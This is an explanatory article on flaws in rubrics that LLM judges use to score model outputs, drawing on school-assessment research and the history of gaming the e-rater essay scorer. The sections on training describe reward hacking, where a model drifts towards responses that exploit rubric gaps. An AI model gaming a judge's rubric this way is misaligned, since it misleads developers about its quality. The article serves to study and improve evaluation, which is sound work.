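# Design failures in rubrics used by AI judges

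## What a rubric for an AI judge is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, usually with points attached to each criterion. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and projects. AI developers now use them to score the output of large language models, usually with another language model as the judge (some researchers call it a verifier or a grader). The judge receives a task, a response and the criteria. It marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the sum of these marks.

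Developers use these scores to compare models on benchmarks and to train new ones. A badly written rubric can rank the wrong model first or reinforce bad behavior during training, even if the judge applies it correctly.

### From marks to a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in full. The benchmark, built at Scale AI, contains 1,100 questions in law and finance. For each question, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight, a nonzero whole number from −10 to 10. Positive weights are for things a good response contains. Negative weights penalize faults, so the judge marks these criteria as met when the fault is present. One example takes points away from a response for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

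The judge records 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it does not. The score is then:

rubric score = (points for met criteria − penalties) ÷ maximum positive points

The score is the sum of wᵢmᵢ over all criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and mᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the response meets that criterion and 0 if not. A response that meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight scores 1.

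Penalties can push a score below zero, and developers handle this in different ways. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all questions, then raise the average to zero if it is negative. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric judging, limits the score of each response to between 0 and 1. A very bad answer can therefore lower a model's average more than an empty one under the first method, but not under the second.

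### A worked example

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. Royal United Hospitals Bath warns in the leaflet *ANT006 Warfarin* that ibuprofen and similar painkillers may increase the risk of bleeding. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, the NHS tells patients to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any new medicine, and says paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

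An invented rubric for this question has four criteria worth 12 points. The first of two responses is fluent and well laid out. It mentions warfarin's bleeding risk, suggests asking a doctor, and names paracetamol as an alternative, but it calls the combination safe. The second response is short and correct but leaves out paracetamol.

| Criterion | Points | Fluent, wrong answer | Short, correct answer |
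|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions bleeding risk | 5 | met | met |
| Advises the user to ask a doctor | 3 | met | met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | met | not met |
| Is clearly organised | 2 | met | met |
| Score | | 12/12 | 10/12 |
| Added penalty: calls the combination safe | −8 | met | not met |
| Score with the penalty | | 4/12 | 10/12 |

The first rubric ranks the dangerous answer above the correct one because none of its criteria covers the point that could hurt the user. The penalty fixes this if it is large enough. A penalty of 1 would still leave the dangerous answer ahead, at 11/12, and a penalty of 2 would produce a tie.

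The score also depends on the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits a response for every fault it avoids and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs. On the five-criterion rubric, the wrong answer then earns 12/20, or 0.60, and the correct one 18/20, or 0.90. The usual formula gives 0.33 and 0.83. Both formulas rank the correct answer higher, but the first nearly doubles the wrong answer's score. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent rescaling when they compare models on one category of criteria at a time, because a category may contain only penalties for some questions.

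### Ranking models and training them

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) explains that the same score can be used to rank responses or as a reward in training. Ranking requires little more than averaging the scores. Akyürek and colleagues scored 20 models this way, and the best reached 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law.

In training, the model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each one against the rubric, and that score becomes the response's reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. With the four-criterion rubric above, the wrong answer about ibuprofen earns a higher reward than the correct one, so training would push the model towards the wrong answer.

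Reward hacking occurs when a model's training score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. The model need not intend this, because responses that happen to exploit a gap in the rubric score higher and so become more common. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) connects this with older results on misspecified rewards, in which hard optimisation against a fixed, imperfect proxy for quality led to reward hacking. A gap that would cause a few misjudged answers in a benchmark can therefore do more damage in training, where the model keeps moving towards whatever scores well.

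### Who writes rubrics, and why their use spread

Experts write some rubrics by hand. For the medical benchmark HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals for their law and finance questions. Work on this scale is expensive, and many developers have a language model write the criteria instead. *The Rules of the Game* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which the model receives the task, sometimes with a good answer or some evidence, and writes the whole rubric at once. Other methods ask the model what separates a preferred response from a rejected one, or revise the criteria during training as the behaviour of the model being trained changes.

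A third approach has models and experts write the rubric together. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the drafts and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the same field reviewed the result and sent back any inadequate criteria.

None of these arrangements guarantees a good rubric. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on JudgeBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had generated naively. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) argues that a rubric written by a physician may be clinically correct without being a valid measuring instrument. A doctor could easily write the four criteria in the ibuprofen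 example and leave out the penalty, because no colleague would call the combination safe.

Rubrics spread quickly in 2025 and 2026 because an earlier training method needed answers that a computer could check against a key or a set of tests. That method had worked well in mathematics and programming, but medical advice and legal analysis have no answer key. Human experts can mark such work, but this is slow and expensive. A judge can also give a single overall score without a rubric, but the standard behind the score is then hidden and the scores tend to be inconsistent. With a rubric, experts can write down the standard once and a judge can apply it to any number of responses.

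According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics shifted from a means of evaluation to a source of reward in these two years. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although developers often document the practice only partly.

Itemised scoring does not suit every task. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks that Chen and colleagues discuss, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the ranking of responses by quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Comparing the responses in pairs gave a correlation of 0.908.

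### Faults in the rubric and faults in the judge

A wrong score can come from the judge or from the rubric. If the short answer about ibuprofen recommends "a different painkiller" and the judge marks the paracetamol criterion as met, the judge has made a mistake that a more careful judge would avoid. The dangerous answer scored 12/12 because of a fault in the rubric. The judge applied every criterion correctly, so a more careful judge would give the same score.

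A judge with more knowledge does not help here, because its instructions often forbid it to use that knowledge. The prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) restricts the judge to the criterion it is scoring and rules out deductions for weaknesses outside it. A judge under such a prompt may have learned that ibuprofen and warfarin are dangerous together, but it must still award the 2 points for clear organisation.

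Rao and Callison-Burch list several faults in the judges themselves: sensitivity to the order of the options, different verdicts on repeated runs, failure to keep criteria separate, and forced verdicts when the evidence is inconclusive. Their toolkit has the judge assess each criterion separately and lets it answer that it cannot assess one. They also had two judges mark the same research reports against the same 931 criteria, so any difference in scores came from the judges. OpenAI's research system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash.

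Researchers can separate judge error from rubric error by changing one thing at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues first give the same responses and rubric to a panel of stronger judges. If the whole panel rejects a mark that the training judge awarded, that suggests judge error. They then ask strong judges to compare responses with and without the rubric. If the rubric reverses the preference of judges who can apply it well, the rubric is probably at fault. The panel can also be wrong, so they treat it as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

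Most routine checks test only the judge, not the rubric. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges mark the same responses to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The experts agreed with each other at 0.589, and the chosen judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts at 0.603, so a human marker would have been no more consistent. The team also asked experts who had not written the tasks to review the criteria, and these reviewers accepted 93.9% of them. This review tests the criteria already in the rubric, but reviewers who accept or reject each one in turn can easily miss a criterion that was left out.

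### The flaws and their names

Researchers use varying names for the ways in which a rubric can go wrong, and Dixit and Hosseini work from RIFT, a published list of eight failure modes. The main flaws are these:

- A vague criterion has wording that leaves the judge to decide what would satisfy it, as "is clearly organised" does.
- A bundled criterion contains several separately scorable requirements, for example "mentions bleeding risk and advises the user to ask a doctor" for 8 points.
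- Overlapping criteria reward or penalise the same property more than once, as would happen if "warns about bleeding" stood next to "mentions bleeding risk"; full duplicates like these are redundant.
- An uncheckable criterion is one that the judge cannot decide from the evidence it has, such as "looked up the interaction in a drug database" when the judge sees only the final answer.
- A missing criterion is a requirement of the task that no item in the rubric tests, like the accuracy of the safety advice in the first version of the example.
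- A badly weighted criterion carries more or fewer points than its importance justifies, as a penalty of 1 for calling the combination safe would.
- A criterion that rewards surface features pays for something visible, such as headings or length, whether or not the content is any good.

Criteria can also be presence-based or absence-based, and neither kind is a flaw in itself. A response meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. It meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a false claim or irrelevant text. All four original criteria for the ibuprofen question are presence-based, so only the penalty covers what the answer should avoid.

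Experts don't always follow rules against these flaws. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to put one aspect into each criterion. Yet in their published sample rubric, for a question about a bank's liquidity, one criterion gives 10 points for stating all four steps of a response plan, so a response with three of the four gets none of those points. The expert may have intended this, if a plan with a missing step is useless. Dixit and Hosseini likewise accept that "all of the following" criteria may suit some medical questions, and leave clinicians to decide whether scoring the items together or separately better reflects the quality of an answer.

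## Rubrics for human markers in schools

Teachers and examiners used rubrics for decades before language models did, and they ran into many of the same flaws. School rubrics differ slightly in that they usually give each criterion a scale and describe the work that belongs at each level. A marker might choose between four levels of organisation, for example, instead of marking the criterion as met or not met.

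James Popham, an assessment specialist, described two ways of scoring in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). With an analytic rubric, the marker scores each criterion separately and may then add up the scores. With a holistic rubric, the marker considers all the criteria together and gives one overall judgement. The rubrics in the previous section are analytic. In *Revitalising rubrics*, Campbell and Bokhove prefer analytic rubrics for feedback, because these treat the criteria one by one, and holistic rubrics for grading, because it needs only one decision.

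### Popham's four flaws

Popham thought most rubrics of the time did not help teaching, and he blamed four flaws. The first two concern how closely the criteria fit the task.

Some criteria were too general. Popham's example, which he admits is slightly exaggerated, describes the top level as "a superior response to the task" that attends to its main parts and its nuances, and the next level down in slightly less flattering words. These descriptions don't tell a marker what makes an answer good. Grant Wiggins, another American assessment specialist, similarly criticized rubrics that describe poor work merely as having less of whatever good work has. In *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics*, Wiggins calls such wording "lazy" because the writer has not asked what distinguishes work at each level.

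Other criteria were too specific. One test showed students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials had to be invented before such bottles could be widely used. Every criterion in its rubric depended on reading that picture correctly. Popham accepted that markers could apply such criteria quickly and would probably agree with each other, but a teacher could not plan lessons around them and a student could not use them to check other work. This objection depends on the rubric's purpose. A rubric that only has to score answers to one question can safely be specific to that question, as the law and finance rubrics in PRBench are.

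The third flaw was excessive length. Detailed scoring rules came from statewide examinations, where they helped markers agree, but busy teachers ignored them. Popham recommended three to five criteria on one or two pages, and put usefulness in teaching ahead of agreement between markers when the two conflicted. The fourth flaw was in how some teachers used rubrics. They drilled students in the particular solution that a test called for instead of teaching the skill.

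Even Popham's model rubric has a gap. It scores a graph from 3 down to 1 on its accuracy, title and labels together. A 3 requires complete accuracy and appropriate labels throughout, and a 2 requires almost as much of both. A 1 describes an inaccurate graph on which fewer than half the labels are appropriate. A perfectly accurate graph with no labels fits none of the three. Because the criterion bundles accuracy with labelling, each marker would have to decide which matters more.

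### Two threats to validity

Wiggins offers a quick test for rubrics. If a student can score high on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* gives the example of an analytical essay marked on organisation, mechanics (spelling, grammar and punctuation) and accuracy. A tidy, correct summary could earn full marks on all three without analysing anything. The first ibuprofen rubric also fails this test.

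Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave a more general account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). For Messick, validity is a matter of what a score means and whether the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from it. The ability or quality that a test should measure is its construct, and two things threaten the link between construct and score:

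- Construct underrepresentation: the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct.
- Construct-irrelevant variance: scores rise or fall with something other than the construct. Difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Accidental clues in the questions raise the scores of people who don't.

Missing criteria cause the first problem, and criteria that reward surface features cause the second. A rubric can easily have both flaws, as the ibuprofen rubric did.

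Essays and projects are open to these threats even when they resemble real work. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, Messick treats the claim that such tasks are "authentic" as a promise that they leave out nothing important, and the claim that they are "direct" as a promise that nothing irrelevant gets in, and both promises need evidence.

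It can be hard to say what is irrelevant. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, spelling belongs in the rubric for a writing course but needs some justification in a history rubric.

The education researcher Susan Brookhart reviewed rubrics in 2018 and advised teachers to replace surface-level criteria with substantive ones. Campbell and Bokhove give two of her examples. Any three sources would satisfy "Has three sources", so a better criterion asks for "a variety of relevant, credible sources". Similarly, requiring a compelling thesis is better than requiring five paragraphs. The better criteria are harder to apply, because markers can easily count sources but may disagree about which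 ones are credible. Descriptions of the levels can help with this. Brookhart thinks much of a rubric's value comes from showing students what work at different levels looks like, which a label such as "excellent" or "average" cannot do.

### Whether rubrics make markers agree

Markers without a rubric can give the same work very different marks. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) describes an exercise in which 100 teachers marked the same essay out of 100. Their marks ran from 60 to the upper 90s, and their guesses about the writer's level ranged from fifth grade to the third year of college.

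Research reviews generally find that rubrics help. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work fairly similarly. A 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, quoted in *What Is a Rubric?*, reported that rubrics make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic, topic-specific and accompanied by sample answers or training for markers. Popham's objection to task-specific criteria was about teaching, so it does not conflict with this finding.

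Rezaei and Lovorn tested the claim with two essays they had written on economic globalisation. One was fluent but did not properly address any part of the question. The other answered every part and used suitable sources, but they had added 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. The markers were education and business students, and many of the education students were already teachers. Each marked one of the essays twice, first without a rubric and then with one. The table gives the average mark out of 100, with the standard deviation, a measure of how far the marks spread, in brackets.

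| Markers | Essay | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Fluent, off the question | 79.6 (10.5) | 68.0 (15.1) |
| Education students | Correct, with errors | 72.8 (10.0) | 58.5 (15.0) |
| Business students | Fluent, off the question | 67.8 (10.2) | 58.4 (14.3) |
| Business students | Correct, with errors | 73.1 (12.6) | 59.2 (14.9) |

In all four groups, marks varied more when markers used the rubric. The rubric also did not improve the correct essay's marks relative to the fluent essay's. Among education students, the fluent essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5, and among business students, the correct essay's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

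The experiment has weaknesses. Different people marked the two essays, everyone marked without the rubric first, and almost nobody had training in this particular rubric. The paper also reports 326 participants in its text but 467 in its tables. The results show that a rubric can fail to make markers agree more closely, but they don't overturn the reviews.

The rubric was probably part of the problem. It gave 25 points each for organisation, argument, and understanding of the goals and implications of globalisation, 15 for sources and 10 for mechanics. The question asked about the history of globalisation, its economic, social and political impacts, and the role of information technology in outsourcing. None of the five headings names these parts, and markers told the researchers that the rubric was too broad. With a separate criterion for each part, markers would have found it harder to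 award points for parts an essay skipped.

High agreement shows that markers apply a rubric's criteria in the same way, not that the criteria are the right ones. If a rubric scored essays only on the number of spelling mistakes, careful markers would agree almost perfectly, but the scores would not measure the quality of the argument. (This matters for essay-scoring software, because spelling and length are easy for a computer to count.) Checking the criteria themselves takes other measures, such as Lawshe's content validity ratio, which depends on how many experts call an item essential. Some statistics also overstate agreement. Rezaei and Lovorn note that a correlation compares only relative positions, so a marker who gives three essays 40, 50 and 60 correlates perfectly with one who gives them 70, 80 and 90.

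### The halo effect

Across all the score sheets in Rezaei and Lovorn's tables, which cover more markers than the four groups above, markers using the rubric gave the fluent essay an average of 68.2 and the correct essay 58.8. Only 2.5 points of that gap came from mechanics. The fluent essay also scored higher for organisation, for argument and for answering the question, where it averaged 18.2 out of 25 against 16.1. It cited no sources, yet markers gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citation, compared with 9.3 for the essay with proper sources. That citation score is a marker's error more than a fault in the rubric, because anyone can see whether an essay cites sources.

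The halo effect occurs when one overall impression influences the judgement of every separate quality. Edward Thorndike introduced the term in 1920, after seeing that ratings of the same men for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly correlated.

A student who organises an essay well may also spell well, so similar scores across criteria do not prove a halo effect. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, separated the two explanations using 2,000 student essays. Four groups of 40 trained markers each scored a single trait: idea development, organisation, voice or conventions. A fifth group of 40 scored all four. Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when different markers scored each trait, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same markers scored them all. The increase suggests a halo effect, although the researchers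 did not assign markers to groups at random.

Lai and colleagues concluded that the four trait scores distinguished at most two qualities of writing. A routine check of agreement between markers would not have revealed this. Two markers of the same essay gave exactly the same score 56% to 61% of the time in the groups that scored a single trait, 54% to 60% of the time in the group that scored all four, and 52% of the time in the group that gave one holistic score. Scoring by trait improved agreement a little, but it did not produce four independent measurements.

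A rubric can also create a halo-like pattern by itself. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) examines a writing test in Western Australia in which about 200 markers scored stories by some 87,000 students. The rubric had nine criteria, seven of them on the same scale from 0 to 7. Total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a student who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. The same students' reading and mathematics scores did not bunch this way.

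The researchers looked for the cause in stages:

1. They had 27 markers score 632 stories, with each marker applying only one criterion to a story. The pattern remained, so a marker's overall impression could not be the main cause.
2. They removed overlaps between criteria. One criterion had rewarded a story for having a beginning and a complication, and another for having two or more connected ideas, so a story that met the first almost automatically met the second. With new wording, 20 markers scored 300 stories, and the pattern weakened only modestly.
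3. They dropped the common scale. A team compared about 100 stories and wrote only as many levels for each criterion as it could tell apart, which came to seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing.

When markers used the redesigned rubric to assess about 72,000 students, the bunching disappeared. It had occurred in each of the five previous years and did not recur in the next three. Humphry and Heldsinger explain that markers with more levels than they can distinguish fall back on a repeated score or a general judgement. A simulation supported this explanation, but the new rubric also changed several of the criteria, so the scale was not the only difference.

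The rubric's index of internal reliability fell slightly after the redesign, from 0.96 to 0.94. Scoring the same quality under several criteria makes the criteria look more consistent, so anyone choosing between the two rubrics by that index would have kept the worse one. Separate marking stops a marker's judgement of one criterion from influencing their judgement of another, but the study shows that it cannot remove overlap written into the rubric.

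### Kohn's objection and the reply

Some critics think better design cannot fix rubrics. Kohn (2006), in *The Trouble with Rubrics*, worries more about rubrics that succeed than about those that fail. Kohn argues that if people accept someone else's narrow criteria, "we can all learn to give a 4 to exactly the same things." The education researcher Linda Mabry had pointed out that markers agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about other qualities, so a classroom that prizes agreement will tend to reward spelling and organisation. Mabry also cited research in which following the rubric raised scores but produced "vacuous" writing. Kohn also cites Maja Wilson's argument that the quality of a piece of writing is more than the sum of its scores, and that each piece should suggest the criteria for judging it.

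Newkirk (2000), an English professor, describes a lesson that shows the problem. A teacher showed children a top-scoring drawing that included a tree, sky, clouds and sun, and a lower-scoring one where some of these were less clear. The children then drew pictures to meet the top level, rated each other's work and spent the rest of the class improving their drawings until each had reached the top level or moved up at least one level. The scores rose, but the children had mainly learned to put the listed things in the picture.

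*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 93 passages from 27 critical publications. It found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Kohn's article partly relies on such evidence, quoting a sixth-grader and a teacher to support its claims about students.

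Campbell and Bokhove summarise the replies to the individual criticisms. Panadero and Jonsson blame narrowing on high stakes, which can distort teaching under any form of assessment. In response to the charge that students merely comply with the criteria, they cite studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected, to monitor their own work and to improve it. *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, a later review by Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), found that in the most successful uses, teachers explained both the rubric and how to use it, and students revised their work after receiving feedback or assessing themselves.

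This is a good answer for classrooms where little depends on the score. It is weaker where a lot depends on the score, because there both sides agree that narrowing can happen and disagree only about the cause.

A separate study by Humphry and Heldsinger offers a test of Wilson's point about the whole and its parts. Twenty judges compared stories in pairs, about 100 pairs each, without scoring separate criteria. The resulting scale correlated at 0.921 with scores from the redesigned rubric. For children's stories, then, a carefully built list of criteria captured most of what judges saw in the whole piece. The study did not test whether children write worse stories once they know the criteria.

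## Essay-scoring software that rewarded length and rare words

Testing companies marked essays by computer long before language models could. Educational Testing Service, which produces the American graduate admissions test called the GRE, began using a program called e-rater in 1999. It measured features that tend to accompany good writing, such as longer words and fewer errors, and combined them into a score without understanding the essays. Its scores on ordinary essays agreed well with human markers' scores, but it also gave top marks to repeated paragraphs and computer-generated nonsense.

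### How e-rater scored an essay

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, separated the qualities that matter in an essay from the measurable features that could stand in for them, which researchers call proxies. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's example of diction. A computer could not tell whether a writer had chosen the right words, but it could count words that were not on a list of common words, which students with better diction probably use more often.

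Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe the program's second version, which used ten proxies:

- Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features): the rate of errors of each kind per word.
- Organisation: how close the essay comes to a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion.
- Development: the average length of those parts.
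- Vocabulary: how rare the words are.
- Word length: the average number of letters per word.
- Topic vocabulary (two features): how closely the words match those in essays on the same topic that people had already scored.

The program converted each feature to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that it could add error rates to word lengths. The score was then:

e-rater score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

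Here zᵢ is the converted value of feature i (reversed for errors, so fewer errors raise the score) and wᵢ is its weight. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human marker's. Experts could choose the weights, or ETS could calculate those that best predicted human scores. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic features together had 15% on average. No feature measured whether a claim was true or an argument made sense.

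Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of length, but length still affected them. For example, the program added 1 to every error count before dividing by the number of words, so a 250-word essay with no errors had the same error rate (1/250) as a 1,000-word essay with three. The organisation and development features depended on length even more. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012) reports that two ETS researchers found both features so closely correlated with word count that word count could replace them.

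### Why agreement with human markers was not enough

Developers usually defended such programs by showing that they agreed with a human marker about as often as two human markers agreed with each other. Attali and Burstein considered this insufficient because a program that only counted words could agree with human markers almost as well, yet would clearly not be valid.

Later ETS research found that a program needed little information about an essay's content to agree with human markers about as closely as they agreed with each other. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (2010), Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani removed the program's two topic features. On GRE essays that argue for a position, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human marker's, compared with 0.74 between two human markers. On essays that analyse someone else's argument, the figures were 0.76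 and 0.79.

The researchers concluded that human markers had not given content much weight either. They may be right, but ordinary essays can't show whether they are, because students who reason well often also write longer essays with fewer mistakes. A program can therefore predict the marks for reasoning without measuring it, but the prediction fails when someone produces those features without the reasoning. Perelman compares this to a house with a large library, whose owner is probably well read even though anyone can buy books by the metre.

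In Messick's terms, e-rater left out much of what makes writing good and gave credit for things that don't. Researchers could find out how much this mattered only by testing it on essays that had the features it measured but were poorly written, or were well written without them.

### The 2001 attempt to fool e-rater

For ETS's *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write essays that would get the wrong score from an earlier version of e-rater. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors, a university language centre coordinator and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for.

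Powers and colleagues gave each writer two GRE questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, with an explanation of why. Two trained readers also scored the essays on the GRE scale from 1 to 6. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do. The researchers then compared e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' scores.

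| Agreement on the 63 essays | Reader and reader | e-rater and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | about 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | about 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

These figures show that human readers could still agree about essays that e-rater scored wrongly. They do not measure e-rater's accuracy on normal tests, because the writers were trying to make it fail.

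Writers found it much easier to raise a score than to lower it. They expected e-rater to overrate 30 essays, and it overrated 26 of them, three by at least three points, five by two to three points, and the other 18 by less. They expected 24 essays to score too low, but only 10 did, none by more than two points.

The largest gaps between e-rater's scores and readers' scores came from repetition. Some writers copied the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated a paragraph but slightly changed the first sentence, used a few new key words and reordered the other sentences. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they used relevant words and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), by the National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, adds that in some essays that got a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from readers, the writers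 used key phrases from the question and simply agreed with an argument they should have analysed. The essays that e-rater underrated included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

ETS responded with filters to detect repeated words and essays that shared little vocabulary with the question. According to a 2014 summary of the study, later versions send repetitive essays to human markers without an e-rater score. When ETS prepared e-rater for the GRE, its filters caught 96% of the position essays and 93% of the argument analyses that human markers had scored 0.

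ETS also limited what e-rater could decide. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni et al., 2012) describes a system in which the human score counted and e-rater was used only to check it. If the two scores differed by more than half a point, a second person marked the essay. One reason for this limit was that e-rater's scores were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human scores for test takers in China and up to 0.18 lower for African American test takers. ETS later gave e-rater a larger role. By 2020, according to the ETS website, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores when the two closely agreed.

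### Perelman's evidence on length

Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that e-rater's agreement with human markers depended mostly on length. Perelman combined data from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and writing tests at MIT to see how well length predicted an essay's score:

| Time to write | Share of the variation in scores that length predicted |
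|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| One hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

In a separate study of psychology essays with no time limit and a maximum of 1,250 words, the share was only 1.7%. The tests differed in other ways too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of time. But the pattern is plausible, because when students have 25 minutes and nothing prepared, how much they write may partly reflect their skill. Length is then a fair guide to ability, but it is of little use to a marker when everyone has time to finish.

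Length can predict scores on a short test without being a quality of good writing. A program that learns from such a test gives credit for length, and students who find this out can pad their essays.

### The BABEL Generator

Supporters of automated scoring replied that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates, Beckman, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang, tested this by building the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. It turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay of long, mostly grammatical sentences full of rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

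The team met once a week and finished the generator in four weeks. Its essays scored high on all four programs the team could try: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. The team could not try Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor because Pearson had refused Perelman access.

To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use an official GRE practice website. *BABEL Generator* lists the results for 38 scored essays, grouped by score in the table.

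| e-rater score out of 6 | Essays | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896–998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558–998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481–536 |

All the essays were nonsense, but their average score was 5.3. The website's comments on the top essays included praise for a "clear and insightful position on the issue". The four essays that got a 4 were the four shortest. To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs. An essay of 1,071 words got a 0, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

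No human marker checked these practice essays. On the real GRE, a person would also have scored them, and the large gap between that score and e-rater's would have brought in another marker. The experiment therefore tested what e-rater's score measured, not whether nonsense essays could get an applicant into graduate school.

### The flag for BABEL essays and Perelman's reply

ETS then looked for a way to catch such essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 of them for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for grammar, coherence and the use of sources, gave lower scores on three tasks, where many essays got a 3. Scores changed little on the fourth task and not at all on the fifth. Cahill and colleagues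 acknowledged that the scores were still much too high.

Researchers trained a classifier on e-rater's features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 90. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the number for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given 89 of these essays a 1 or judged them impossible to score, and had given the other a 2, so the flag did almost no harm to honest students.

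The classifier worked because BABEL essays had extreme feature values. Their word-rarity values were so high that they did not overlap with those of real essays. The scoring formula had no upper limit above which it treated rare words as suspicious, so it added points for the same property that the classifier used to detect the essays.

Perelman replied that the flag was "a solution in search of a problem", since no student could run the BABEL Generator during an exam. Students could still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and test preparation companies already taught them how to exploit e-rater. He also cited ETS's own results, in which the new version still gave almost every BABEL essay a 5 on one task, probably the TOEFL's comparison of two sources.

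Cahill and colleagues had already written that students were unlikely to produce such text and that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between pairs of words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four tasks but less well on the comparison of sources, and it was not yet part of the score.

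The flag did what ETS designed it to do, and a testing company has good reason to block a trick the press has publicized. But the flag did not change how e-rater scored the essays that got past it, which was Perelman's main objection.

Perelman had less evidence that ordinary students could gain much from rare words. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman considered 5% too little to test the strategy. The evidence that students gained from memorised text is stronger, though still indirect. E-rater scored essays from mainland China higher than human markers did, and ETS researchers suggested that this might be partly due to coaching schools there, where students memorised long passages for the test.

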